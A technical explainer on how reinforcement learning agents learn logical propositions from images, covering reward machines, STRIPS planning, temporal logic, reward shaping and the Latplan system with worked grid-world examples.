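# Learning Logical Symbols from Pixels for Planning and Reward Specification in Reinforcement Learning

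## Propositions, planners and reward machines

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible. An automated planner instead works out a sequence of actions in advance, using a description of what each action does. That description must be written in symbols, which are short statements such as "the agent is at the door" that are true or false at any given moment. Reward machines, which are finite-state machines that engineers use to specify multi-stage tasks for RL agents, use the same kind of statement. However, an RL agent with a deep neural network often receives only pixel values. The methods in this area learn to turn pixels into these statements.

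### A grid, an image and a task

*Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) uses a small grid world inspired by Minecraft, which will serve as the example throughout. Four separate cells contain a pickaxe, a gem, a door and lava, and the rest are empty. At every step the agent receives a 64 by 64 pixel colour image of the grid with the agent in it. The agent must visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door at least once each, in any order. The lava is harmless, and the gem is irrelevant to the task.

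Suppose the door, the lava, an empty cell and the pickaxe lie in a row from left to right, with the gem directly above the lava and the agent's starting cell directly above the gem. The agent walks down to the gem, down to the lava, left to the door, right to the lava, right to the empty cell and right to the pickaxe. It stands on the lava after its second and fourth moves, and the two images are identical, but the best next move is different. The first time, the agent still has to reach the door and the pickaxe, and the shortest route starts with a step left. The second time, only the pickaxe is left, so the agent should go right. An agent that chooses its move from the current image alone has to treat both moments the same way, because the image shows which item it is standing on but not which items it stood on earlier.

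RL theory describes the problem using the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an agent in an environment. An MDP consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a probability p(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ ≤ 1, which usually makes later rewards count for less. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for a policy that maximises the expected value of its discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. "Markov" means that none of these functions takes the history as an argument.

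In the grid, the states are images and the actions are moves in four directions. The image shows where the agent stands, so the image and the move together determine the next image, but they don't determine the reward. A step from the empty cell onto the pickaxe should earn 1 if the agent has already been to the lava and the door, and 0 if it hasn't, yet r(s, a, s′) can have only one value for that step. A reward that depends on the history of states and actions in this way is non-Markovian. One popular remedy is a recurrent neural network, which compresses the sequence of past observations into a vector. Umili and colleagues point out that it needs no prior knowledge of the task, but that nothing guarantees the vector keeps the information the agent needs. The alternative is to write down what matters about the past, which requires a vocabulary for describing it.

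### The vocabulary and the labelling function

A proposition is a statement about the environment that is true or false at each moment. The grid needs five of them: the agent is at the pickaxe, at the gem, at the door, at the lava, or on an empty cell. A predicate is a proposition with slots for objects. At(x) is a predicate, and putting the door in the slot yields the proposition At(door). Chen, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *AI Planning*, a primer on the field, use in(x, y), which becomes in(dog, bedroom) once both slots are full. A predicate with k slots in a world of n objects gives up to nᵏ propositions, so a handful of predicates can describe a great many situations. (Planning researchers call this slot-filling "grounding". It has little to do with the symbol grounding that comes up below, and the double use of the word causes some confusion.)

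The labelling function, L, connects the vocabulary to the environment. It takes a state and returns the set of propositions that hold there, so for any image in which the agent stands on the door, L returns {door}. In symbols, L: S → 2ᴾ, where P is the set of propositions and 2ᴾ is the set of all its subsets. The inputs and outputs of L vary between papers. In the grid exactly one of the five propositions holds at a time, so Umili and colleagues let L return a single symbol. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a mining robot whose proposition for gold holds only when the robot digs in a gold-bearing cell, so L takes the state before, the action and the state after.

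### What a planner does with propositions

To a classical planner, a state simply is a set of propositions. Whatever the set leaves out counts as false, a convention that planning researchers call the closed-world assumption. Actions come in a format that goes back to STRIPS, a formalism that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, an add list of propositions that it makes true, and a delete list of propositions that it makes false. For the grid one action with two slots will do:

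- Go(x, y)
- preconditions: At(x)
- add: At(y), Visited(y)
- delete: At(x)

If state s contains all the preconditions of action a, the next state is s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a). The action removes the propositions in its delete list, adds those in its add list, and leaves the rest unchanged. From {At(start)}, the action Go(start, lava) leads to {At(lava), Visited(lava)}, and Go(lava, door) then leads to {At(door), Visited(lava), Visited(door)}. PDDL, introduced in 1998, is the standard language for writing such descriptions in a file that planners can load.

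The planner receives the objects, the actions, the starting state and a goal, here Visited(pickaxe) ∧ Visited(lava) ∧ Visited(door), and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. "Classical" means that the problem is discrete, every action has one certain outcome, and the planner has access to the whole state. Most strong planners use a heuristic h(s), an estimate of the distance from state s to the goal. The A* algorithm always expands the state with the lowest g + h, where g is the distance covered so far, and it returns a shortest plan as long as h never overestimates. In the grid, the number of items still to visit never overestimates, because each Go action visits at most one of them. The starting state scores 0 + 3 = 3. A detour to the gem scores 1 + 3 = 4, so A* finds a three-step plan without exploring the detour further. A planner can derive its own heuristic from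 the action descriptions, for instance by solving an easier problem in which actions never make anything false. Planning is still very hard in the worst case (EXPSPACE-complete, as Chen and colleagues report), and planners rely on the structure that the symbols expose.

This plan does not include pixels or individual moves. Go(door, pickaxe) takes three steps in the layout above, and a lower-level policy, called a skill, has to carry them out. No image shows whether Visited(lava) is true. The planner adds this proposition to its state using the description of Go. It therefore solves the memory problem by keeping track of past visits in its own model of the world. An RL agent usually has no such model, so this record has to be kept somewhere else.

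### The reward machine

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) encoded the reward function as a small automaton that runs alongside the environment (*Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*). They observed that RL usually treats the reward function as a black box even though somebody had to program it, so any stages in that program can be shown to the agent.

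A reward machine is a tuple ⟨U, P, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩ with a starting state u₀ in U, where U is a finite set of machine states and P is the set of propositions. The transition function δᵤ: U × 2ᴾ → U gives the next machine state, and the reward function δᵣ: U × 2ᴾ → ℝ gives the reward. At each step, the environment moves to a new state s′, the labelling function returns σ = L(s′), and the machine outputs the reward δᵣ(u, σ) and moves from u to δᵤ(u, σ). *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) calls this the simple version and adds terminal states at which the task ends. In the paper's general version, the machine outputs a reward function of s, a and s′ at each step instead of a single number. The paper uses this version for a simulated running robot that receives a bonus for each lap and a small penalty at every step for large forces in its joints.

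The machine for the grid has eight states, one for each subset of {pickaxe, lava, door}, and its current state is the set of those items visited so far. If the current item is one of the three, the machine adds it to the set. Otherwise the state doesn't change. Here the reward is 1 on entering the full set and 0 at every other step. Umili and colleagues instead use a form of reward shaping, with graded rewards that rise as the machine gets closer to the full set. The walk described earlier then runs as follows.

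| Move | Agent's cell | Label | Machine state after the move | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | empty | empty | { } | – |
| 1 | gem | gem | { } | 0 |
| 2 | lava | lava | {lava} | 0 |
| 3 | door | door | {lava, door} | 0 |
| 4 | lava | lava | {lava, door} | 0 |
| 5 | empty | empty | {lava, door} | 0 |
| 6 | pickaxe | pickaxe | {lava, door, pickaxe} | 1 |

Moves 2 and 4 end with the same image and label but in different machine states. The agent could collect the three items in six different orders. Each order takes the machine through four of its eight states, and all six end in the same state.

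### Why the pair is Markovian

Suppose the agent now bases its decisions on the pair ⟨s, u⟩, the image together with the machine state. After action a the environment draws s′ from p(s′ | s, a), as before. The new machine state is δᵤ(u, L(s′)) and the reward is δᵣ(u, L(s′)). Both depend on u and s′ and on nothing earlier, so the pairs form an ordinary MDP over S × U, with transition probabilities

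p′(⟨s′, u′⟩ | ⟨s, u⟩, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

A policy earns the same expected return in this product MDP as in the original problem with its reward machine. Any RL algorithm can therefore run on the product MDP, and algorithms proven to converge to an optimal policy keep that guarantee.

With γ = 0.9, the best achievable return at ⟨lava, {lava, door}⟩ is 0.9, because the agent is two moves from its reward. At ⟨lava, {lava}⟩ it is four moves away, and the best return is 0.9³, about 0.73. An agent that sees only the image would have to give both situations the same value. Using pairs instead of images increases the number of states only modestly. A grid with 30 cells has 30 images and at most 240 pairs, whereas four directions already allow 4,096 different sequences of six moves.

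Toro Icarte and colleagues show that a reward machine with one state can express any Markovian reward, and that machines with more states can express any reward that depends on the history only through a finite set of regular expressions, the patterns that finite automata can recognise. These patterns can include loops, alternatives and prohibitions. They can't include open-ended counting, which would need unlimited states, so no reward machine can base its reward on the total number of times the agent has stood on the gem.

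### Writing the task in temporal logic

Drawing eight states by hand is bearable. A fourth item would make it sixteen, and every further item doubles the number again. Designers therefore often write the task as a formula and let a program build the machine. The usual language is linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators about time to the familiar "and", "or" and "not". F φ ("eventually") holds at a moment if φ is true then or at some later moment. G φ ("always") holds if φ is true from then on. φ U ψ ("until") holds if ψ comes true at some point and φ stays true up to that point. RL episodes end, so many authors use LTLf, the version for finite sequences. The task in the grid is

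F pickaxe ∧ F lava ∧ F door.

Such a formula can be turned into an automaton by tracking which parts remain to be satisfied as the labels come in. Once the agent has stood on the lava, F lava is satisfied and drops out, leaving F pickaxe ∧ F door. A gem or an empty cell leaves the formula unchanged. Only eight different remainders can arise, including the one with nothing left to do, and each is a state of the machine. Umili and colleagues likewise translate the LTLf formula into a deterministic finite automaton, then attach a reward to each state.

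Small changes to the formula have predictable effects on the machine. Fixing the order, as in F(pickaxe ∧ F(lava ∧ F door)), reduces the machine from eight states to four. Forbidding the gem with G ¬gem adds one state, where the machine stays permanently once the agent steps on the gem.

This idea predates reward machines. Toro Icarte and colleagues cite work on rewards in temporal logic from 1996 onwards. They also describe a popular earlier method that turns the LTL formula into an automaton, rewards the agent when the automaton accepts, and learns over the product of environment and automaton. Reward machines added freedom in which rewards to give and when. They also came with learning algorithms that use the structure of the machine, whereas the earlier method only tracked the automaton's current state.

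### Where the labels come from

The planner, the reward machine and the formula all need the propositions to be supplied, and most of the early work assumed that they were. The learning algorithm that Toro Icarte and colleagues published in 2018 takes the labelling function L as an input. Their running example was an office grid in which the agent fetches coffee and mail, and the proposition for a location holds when the agent is there. One line of code can check this by comparing two pairs of coordinates. The other environments in the 2020 account are no harder to label, because their propositions concern facts the simulator already stores, such as whether one ball is touching another or a robot is passing a marked point.

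In the 2019 paper *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues had an agent build its own reward machine from experience, but the method still required a finite set of ready-made detectors for the propositions. The machine served as a memory in environments where the agent sees only the room it is in. The 2020 account assumes that the detectors work perfectly, calls this assumption unrealistic for many real-world problems, and says that nobody yet knew how to learn a machine and a labelling function together.

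L is used to calculate rewards during training, but the agent still needs it afterwards, because the policy takes u as an input and the agent can only keep u up to date by applying L after every step. Without a labelling function, the agent cannot track which stage of the task it has reached once it leaves the simulator. A faulty labelling function may also make u wrong for the rest of the episode.

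A 64 by 64 colour image is a list of 12,288 numbers, none of which gives the position of the door, so there are no coordinates to compare. A person could label every possible image of a grid this small in a few minutes, but a robot's camera almost never produces the same image twice. Umili and colleagues expect that learning L in realistic environments would take a lot of labelled data.

An earlier version of this difficulty appears in cognitive science. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols in a formal system could have meaning that doesn't depend on the people who read them, and compared the problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. A planner illustrates the problem, since it will find the same plan if "door" is replaced with "Q7" throughout the PDDL file.

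RL researchers use Harnad's term for a narrower engineering problem than his, which concerned minds. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem as associating the words of a language with states of the world. Solving it means replacing the handwritten L with a grounder, a learned approximation, usually a neural network, that can make mistakes. Umili and colleagues' agent has to solve the whole problem, because it starts with the eight-state machine but is given no information about what a pickaxe, a gem or a door looks like.

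## How a deep reinforcement learning agent uses symbols once it has them

Suppose for now that the labelling function L always gives correct values, called oracle labels, because the simulator supplies them or because somebody wrote reliable detectors. An agent with oracle labels can use the propositions in two main ways. A planner can choose subgoals for the agent, or a reward machine can track the agent's progress and help it learn more from each step.

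### A planner that hands out subgoals

In the grid, the planning action Go(lava, door) specifies what changes but not which moves to make. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *SDRL*, turned every such action into a skill that a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the return of each possible move, learns from pixels. The skill may start in any image where the action's starting propositions hold, and it stops when the resulting propositions hold. For Go(lava, door), it starts on the lava and stops once L returns {door}. Training runs in a loop:

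1. The planner searches the symbolic description for a sequence of actions and passes them to a controller one at a time.
2. The controller practises the skill for the current action. It earns a bonus when the target propositions come true, and otherwise only what the environment pays.
3. A second learner, the meta-controller, scores the action. If the skill succeeded in at least 90% of the last 100 episodes, the score reflects the reward it brought in. Otherwise the score is a large penalty.
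4. The planner takes in the scores and looks for a plan with a higher total than the last one. Untried actions start with a very high score, which makes the planner try them. The loop ends when no better plan exists.

The penalty in step 3 lets the system drop actions that look fine in the symbolic description but that the controller can't learn to carry out.

The main test was the first room of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player earns 100 points for fetching a key and 300 for opening a door with it. Doing both takes more than 200 joystick moves, and a plain deep Q-network often scores 0. Lyu and colleagues wrote a description of the room with six locations, which gave 13 subtasks. Over ten runs, the agent first found the key after about 0.5 million samples and settled on the full 400 points at around 1.5 million, using seven of the ten skills it had learned. An earlier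 hierarchical method that tied its subgoals to objects and had no planner did not reliably reach 400 points by 2.5 million samples. Because people supplied the room description and the custom code that labeled the player, skull, ladders and platforms in the image, the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of planning from that of this extra knowledge.

*Leveraging Symbolic Planning Models in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Illanes, Yan and colleagues, 2019) contains a cleaner comparison. All agents had the same pretrained skills, and in the main comparison they also had the same reward function and differed only in whether a plan restricted their choice of skill. After the planner finds a sequence of actions, the method removes ordering constraints that the goal doesn't need. In the grid, this leaves three visits in any order. The method then turns the plan into a reward machine,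 which here is the same eight-state machine as before. In state {lava}, the agent may choose the skill for the door or the pickaxe, but not the one for the gem, because visiting the gem would not change the machine's state.

RL then chooses among the permitted skills. This is useful because the planner counts actions, not moves. Visiting the lava, the door and the pickaxe takes three Go actions in any order, but visiting them in the order listed takes six moves, while starting with the pickaxe takes seven.

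On new tasks in the office grid, after 10,000 training episodes, the plan-restricted agent's solutions were about 3 steps longer than the best ones found. The gap was about 6 steps with a fixed order and more than 12 with no restriction. An unrestricted agent needed over 30,000 episodes to catch up. In a larger Minecraft-like grid, it needed almost 500,000 episodes to match the restricted agent's results after 100,000. In a continuous world with moving farm animals, the restricted agent found the shorter solution in 86.7% of 8,000 runs, although its solutions still averaged over 30 steps longer than the optimum.

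Assigning subgoals to separate skills has a drawback, because a skill rewarded for reaching its subgoal has no incentive to prepare for the next one. Toro Icarte and colleagues observed this in a simulated robot that had to run back and forth between two points. With a separate skill for each direction, the robot ran at full speed to the turning point, overshot it, and completed about 6 laps per episode. An agent that learned the whole task at once slowed down before the turn and completed 9.

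A plan may also require a skill to do something it can't. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning with Incremental Knowledge for Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Panda, Genest and Easwaran (2026) trained a movement skill in an empty maze and then used it in mazes with walls. Their planner initially treats the way as clear, then corrects its map and plans again whenever the skill fails. In the hardest of three mazes, the agent first reached its goal after about 209 steps on average, compared with 17,456 for a method that maps the maze before planning. The agent received its own coordinates, so it didn't have to interpret images.

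### Shaping the reward

The machine for the grid gives no reward until the task is complete, so an untrained agent can wander for a long time without feedback. Adding bonuses can provide earlier feedback, but it can also change which behaviour is best. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a bonus given at every step can favour longer episodes or make it worthwhile to delay finishing.

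Potential-based shaping avoids this problem. It assigns a number Φ(u), called the potential, to each machine state and replaces the reward r with

r′ = r + γΦ(u′) − Φ(u).

Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The reason is that the added terms largely cancel. Over an episode of T steps, their discounted sum is

Σ γᵗ(γΦ(uₜ₊₁) − Φ(uₜ)) = γᵀΦ(u_T) − Φ(u₀),

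because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If Φ is 0 wherever an episode can end, only −Φ(u₀) is left, and that is the same for every policy. Single steps around a loop may still earn a positive shaping reward, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, but no policy can raise its total by going in circles.

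Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the potentials automatically. They treat the machine as a small MDP in which the agent chooses the next label, calculate the best return v(u) from each state u, and set Φ(u) = −v(u). In the grid with γ = 0.9, v is 0.81 with three items to go, 0.9 with two and 1 with one. The six-move walk then earns the following rewards.

| Move | Label | Items still to visit | Φ after the move | Task reward | Shaping reward |
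|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | empty | 3 | −0.81 | – | – |
| 1 | gem | 3 | −0.81 | 0 | 0.081 |
| 2 | lava | 2 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | door | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | lava | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 5 | empty | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 6 | pickaxe | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The steps that make progress on moves 2 and 3 get no shaping reward, but they take the agent to states where ordinary steps get a larger one, which rises from 0.081 to 0.09 and then to 0.1. The discounted shaping rewards add up to 0.81, which is −Φ(u₀).

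Because all endings must have the same potential, failure also earns a shaping reward. If stepping on the gem ended the episode, the first move would earn 0.81, more than any other step before the last. A successful episode earns the same total shaping reward, so only the task reward would distinguish failure from success. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) works through a similar case in a navigation task where lava is deadly. At half the starting distance from the goal, a step into the lava earns a shaping reward of 0.5, while the best step forward earns at most 0.12. The theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but not that the agent will find it quickly.

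### One step, many lessons

The agent has the whole reward machine, so it can work out what a step would have earned in any other machine state. On move 3 of the walk, it steps from the lava to the door while the machine is in {lava}, and the reward is 0. If it had already been to the pickaxe, the same step would have completed the task and earned 1. The agent can learn this before it has touched the pickaxe, because the machine's state doesn't affect how the environment responds to a move.

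Toro Icarte and colleagues call these counterfactual experiences. After each step from s to s′ by action a, the agent trains on one experience for every machine state ū in which the task is still running:

⟨s, ū, a, δᵣ(ū, L(s′)), s′, δᵤ(ū, L(s′))⟩.

In the grid, one move yields seven experiences. On move 3, four of the seven describe situations that can't occur, such as standing on the lava with no visit to the lava recorded. These four waste some computation but are otherwise harmless. The learning algorithm has to be off-policy, meaning it can learn from experience its current policy didn't produce. Q-learning, which estimates the return of each action in each state, is off-policy and still converges to an optimal policy with these extra experiences. Each step requires more computation, and the amount grows with the number of machine states.

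In 60 runs on four office-grid tasks, Q-learning with counterfactual experiences quickly learned to solve all four optimally and far outperformed Q-learning on the plain pairs ⟨s, u⟩. The gap was much larger on ten Minecraft-like maps, where Toro Icarte and colleagues describe plain Q-learning as hopeless. The robot that ran 9 laps also used counterfactual experiences, but they helped much less when the robot had to pass five points in a row, since an agent that never gets past the early points learns little about the later ones. Separate skills worked best on that task. Shaping helped Q-learning in the office and Minecraft-like grids, with or without counterfactual experiences, but it made every method worse when one agent had to learn ten tasks in a continuous world of bouncing balls.

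### Results with camera images and logical rules

*Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation* (Camacho, Varley and colleagues, 2021) applied these ideas to images. A simulated robot arm received an overhead picture of a table and chose a pixel at which to pick up or put down a block. Hard-coded detectors supplied the propositions, such as whether the gripper held a block, and the method built the reward machine from demonstrations. Each machine state has potential γᵈ, where d is the number of transitions left to the goal. A step that makes progress therefore earns 0, while a wasted step earns a small negative reward. In the grid, a wasted step with one item to go would earn −0.09. The method needs no separate task reward because the goal has the highest potential.

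In a task that required stacking one red block on another, a network with shaping but no access to the machine state mixed up picking and placing, even though the image shows whether one or two blocks are on the table. When the simulator changed the colour of the blocks depending on whether the gripper was holding one, the same network did as well as the full method. The machine state seems to have helped by supplying information that the network struggled to extract from a few pixels. In a longer task with three blocks and three bins, the full method needed 2,000 training steps. Shaping alone needed 10,000 to reach an acceptable success rate, and the machine state alone never led to a good policy.

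*From End-to-end to Step-by-step* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar advantage in image-based grid worlds with a key, a locked door and lava. On the hardest level, an agent with a handcrafted state machine converged quickly, while standard deep RL failed.

Propositions can also directly guide which action the agent chooses. *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (Murari, Veronese and Meli, 2026) adds logical rules to PPO, an RL algorithm that limits how far the policy changes in each update. One rule recommends opening a locked door when the agent carries a key of the same colour. The first variant multiplies the probability of recommended actions by up to 2, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1, so one recommended action among four equally likely ones goes from 25% to at most 40%. The second adds a term to the training loss that pulls the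 policy towards the rules. Both effects fade during training.

The rules came from small tasks and covered only part of the harder ones. In a 16 by 16 grid with four keys, only the first variant came close to the best possible return. The second ended with the highest return on the two harder office tasks. A reward-machine baseline earned no reward in an 8 by 8 grid with four keys, but it used hand-set bonuses and no counterfactual experiences, so this result is weak evidence about the methods described above.

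### What each use needs from the symbols

A planner needs propositions that predict which actions are possible and what follows from them. If two images have the same propositions, the same skills should work in both and lead to the same propositions afterwards. A vocabulary with no word for "locked" fails this test, because the planner will send the agent through doors it can't open. (For a given set of skills, there is a proof of exactly which symbols are enough.)

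A reward machine only needs the distinctions that affect reward. In the grid, L could return "empty" for the gem as well without changing the reward for any walk, but a planner trying to reach the gem could not use those labels. Camacho and colleagues require their detectors to separate goal states from all others, because otherwise the machine could not detect when the task was complete.

People who read the symbols need "door" to be true when the agent is at the door, but the planner and the reward machine do not. A grounder could swap two labels, returning "door" at the pickaxe and "pickaxe" at the door. On the six-move walk, the machine would then go from {lava} to {lava, pickaxe} instead of {lava, door}, but it would still give a reward of 1 on the sixth move. Every other walk would also earn the same rewards, because the task treats the three items alike.

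The planner's predictions also come true. The agent practises the skill for Go(lava, door) until "door" holds, so the skill reliably takes it to the pickaxe, and At(door) is then true according to the grounder. This is a simple example of a reasoning shortcut, an unintended assignment of meanings that fits the task and the data. Neither the rewards nor the success of the plans would reveal it, but anyone who read in the log that the agent was at the door would be misled. If the designer then asked for the pickaxe and told the agent to stay away from the door (F pickaxe ∧ G ¬door), the agent would go to the door and stay away from the pickaxe.

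## Learning propositions for a planner from unlabelled images

In all the systems described so far, people chose the propositions. Even Umili and colleagues' agent, which has to learn what a door looks like, starts with five fixed symbols and a machine that uses them. Latplan, the system Asai and Fukunaga (2017) present in *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space*, produces its own propositions and actions from pairs of images that show a scene before and after an action. The pairs have no labels for what the images contain or which action took place. A standard planner then uses these propositions and actions to find a sequence of actions that leads from one image to another.

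### From image pairs to a plan

The most complete version is in *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (Asai, Kajino and colleagues, 2021), a longer paper that reuses the earlier title.

1. A neural network called the state autoencoder learns to compress each image into a string of bits and to rebuild the image from those bits. Each bit serves as a proposition.
2. Another part of the network learns a set of actions over the bits, and a program writes their preconditions, add lists and delete lists to a PDDL file.
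3. The user supplies an image of the current scene and an image of the goal. The encoder, which is the compressing half of the autoencoder, turns both into bits.
4. A planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current bits to the goal bits.
5. The decoder, which is the other half of the autoencoder, turns every state along the plan back into an image. Without this step a person could not tell what the plan does, because the bits have no readable meaning.

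One of the test problems was the 8-puzzle, in which the player slides eight tiles around a three-by-three frame until they are in order. The tiles were marked with handwritten digits, and Latplan had no built-in representation of tiles, digits or slides.

A string of n bits can represent 2ⁿ different scenes, so a grid with 30 cells needs at least 5 bits. Asai and colleagues tried 50, 100 and 300 bits because the smallest workable number is hard to find. Hashing the pixels would also produce bits, but two photographs of the same scene in slightly different light would get unrelated codes, and the bits could not be converted back into images.

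### How a network learns to output bits

Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps that reduce its error, which only works if the output changes smoothly with the weights. A bit jumps from 0 to 1, so it doesn't show which way to adjust them. Rounding the values after training fails too, because the decoder was trained only on values in between and can't rebuild an image from zeros and ones.

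Latplan gets around this with Binary Concrete, the two-option case of a technique called Gumbel-softmax. For each bit the encoder outputs a number l, where a high value means "true" and a low value means "false". The decoder then receives

z = sigmoid((l + log u − log(1 − u)) / τ).

Here sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, u is a random number between 0 and 1, and τ is a "temperature" that falls from 5 to 0.5 during training. For l = 1, two draws of u give the following values.

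| u | Noise added to l | z at τ = 5 | z at τ = 0.5 | z at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | −1.39 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

At a high temperature, z stays near the middle and changes smoothly with l, so training can improve the weights. As the temperature falls, z moves towards 0 or 1 and the decoder learns to work with nearly binary input. The noise makes z random. When l = 1, z exceeds 0.5 in 73% of draws at any temperature, because sigmoid(1) is 0.73. After training, Latplan removes the noise and outputs 1 whenever l is 0 or more.

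The loss for a single image x is

loss = ‖x − x̃‖² / 2σ² + β Σᵢ KL(qᵢ ‖ ε),

where x̃ is the rebuilt image, σ is a constant (0.1 in these experiments) and qᵢ = sigmoid(lᵢ) is the probability that bit i comes out true. The first term penalises errors in the pixels. The second penalises bits that stray from a default probability ε, called the prior, and β sets its weight. For one bit it equals

KL(q ‖ ε) = q log(q/ε) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − ε)).

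The standard choice is ε = 0.5, which treats true and false as equally likely before any evidence from the image. This is harmless if the aim is only to compress images, but it causes problems for a planner.

### When the same scene gets different bits

Asai and Kajino (2019), in *Towards Stable Symbol Grounding with Zero-Suppressed State AutoEncoder*, found that Latplan could encode the same scene in several ways, and named this the symbol stability problem. It arises mostly in spare bits, which the decoder ignores. The 8-puzzle needs only 19 bits, for example, so a 100-bit encoder has 81 to spare. Only the KL term acts on a spare bit, and with a prior of ε = 0.5 that term is smallest when the bit's probability of being true is q = 0.5 (logit l = 0). This is the threshold between false and true, so slight noise in the image can flip the bit, even though the reconstructed image still looks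 perfect.

A planner treats two states as different if even one bit differs. Suppose the goal image shows the agent at the door, and camera noise has set spare bit 7 to true. The learned actions lead to the door with bit 7 false, so the state doesn't match the goal and the planner keeps searching. If no action changes bit 7, it eventually reports that no plan exists. Unstable bits also waste computation, since ten of them can give one scene up to 1,024 codes and the planner may explore the same cell under many of them.

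Asai and Kajino also found that the published Latplan code had the wrong sign in front of the KL term, so it pushed bits away from q = 0.5 instead of towards it. They concluded that the original experiments would not have succeeded without this accident.

Their own remedy, the zero-suppressed autoencoder, adds α Σᵢ zᵢ to the loss. This penalizes every true bit, so a bit stays true only if the decoder needs it. To measure the effect, they encoded each of 100 images 100 times with fresh noise and calculated the variance of each bit. On the 8-puzzle with 100 bits, the average variance was 0.084 with the textbook loss, 0.0086 with the accidental sign and 0.0000037 with zero suppression. (A coin flip has a variance of 0.25.) In Lights Out, a game in which pressing a lamp switches that lamp and its neighbours, zero suppression reduced the number of bits that ever turned true from 100 to 16, the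 minimum for a board of 16 lamps.

Asai and Kajino then gave the planner a complete list of transitions, so that only the encoding could cause failures, and added strong Gaussian noise to the start and goal images of 100 problems. Switching encoders raised the number of solved problems from 6 to 48 with 64 bits, and from 6 to 33 with 100 bits. Without noise, the planner solved all 100 with either encoder. These results used α = 0.7. With α = 0.2 and 100 bits, the planner solved only 2 of the noisy problems, although Asai and Kajino describe α as easy to choose.

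The 2021 version of Latplan gets a similar effect by changing the prior to ε = 0.1. The penalty on a bit is then 0 at q = 0.1, 0.51 at q = 0.5 and 2.30 at q = 1. A spare bit settles at q = 0.1, where l is about −2.2, so small disturbances no longer push it over the threshold. Asai and colleagues compare this to the closed-world assumption, because a proposition is false unless the image provides evidence for it.

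The new prior made the bits more stable, but its effect on planning was mixed. On 280 problems with clean images, the final version of Latplan found at most 256 valid plans with ε = 0.1 and 248 with ε = 0.5. On noisy images, the best totals were 238 and 236. The prior had a clearer effect on plan length. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes around a warehouse, 97% of the valid plans were as short as possible with ε = 0.1, against about 79% with ε = 0.5. For both values of ε, the comparison used the best training settings for each puzzle, which may hide some of the new prior's advantage.

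### Forcing the actions into STRIPS form

The planner also needs actions. The simplest version of Latplan turns every observed pair of images into a separate action. If the bits change from 0011 to 0101, the action requires exactly 0011, adds the second bit and deletes the third. Such a model can only replay transitions from its data. The next version grouped transitions into a limited number of actions and trained a network to predict their results. The network generalised to new states, but it was a black box, with no preconditions or effects from which the planner could derive a heuristic. Attempts to translate it into PDDL produced files that planners couldn't process.

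The encoding determines whether a short list of STRIPS actions exists. A grid with five rows and six columns allows 98 moves between neighbouring cells. If the encoder has one bit for each row and each column, a step from column 2 to column 3 deletes the same bit and adds the same bit in every row, so 18 actions cover every move. If the encoder gives the cells arbitrary codes, each of the 98 moves may change a different set of bits.

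Later versions therefore train the encoding and the actions together, using a form of action that can only behave like STRIPS. The network computes the next state as

z′ = BinaryConcrete(m(z) + e(a)),

where m turns each bit back into an ordinary number without reversing the order of true and false, and e(a) is a list of numbers that depends only on the action. Suppose m maps false to −1 and true to +1. If an action contributes +3 to some bit, the sum is 2 or 4, so the bit always ends up true and belongs in the add list. With −3 it always ends up false and belongs in the delete list. With 0.2 the sums are −0.8 and 1.2, and the bit keeps its value. No other behaviour is possible. A program reads off the lists by applying the action to a state of all zeros, to find the bits that turn on, and to a state of all ones, to find the bits that turn off.

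The loss now covers a whole pair of images x₀ and x₁. Write z₀ and z₁ for their codes, z₂ for the code that the action model predicts from z₀, and R for the pixel error:

loss = R(x₀, z₀) + ½R(x₁, z₁) + ½R(x₁, z₂) + β₁KL(z₀ ‖ ε) + β₂KL(a ‖ p(a | z₀)) + ½β₃KL(z₁ ‖ z₂).

The β₂ term compares the action inferred from both images with the actions that seem possible from the first image alone. The β₃ term compares the actual next code with the predicted one. It rises when an encoding makes the actions irregular, so training moves towards encodings that need only a few regular actions.

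Preconditions were harder to learn. For each action, AMA3+ kept the bits that had the same value in every state where the action had occurred. This misses patterns such as "exactly one of these two bits is true". AMA4+, the final version, also learns every action in reverse, using the same mechanism to predict the first state from the second. The bits that an action sets in reverse are the ones that must have held before it.

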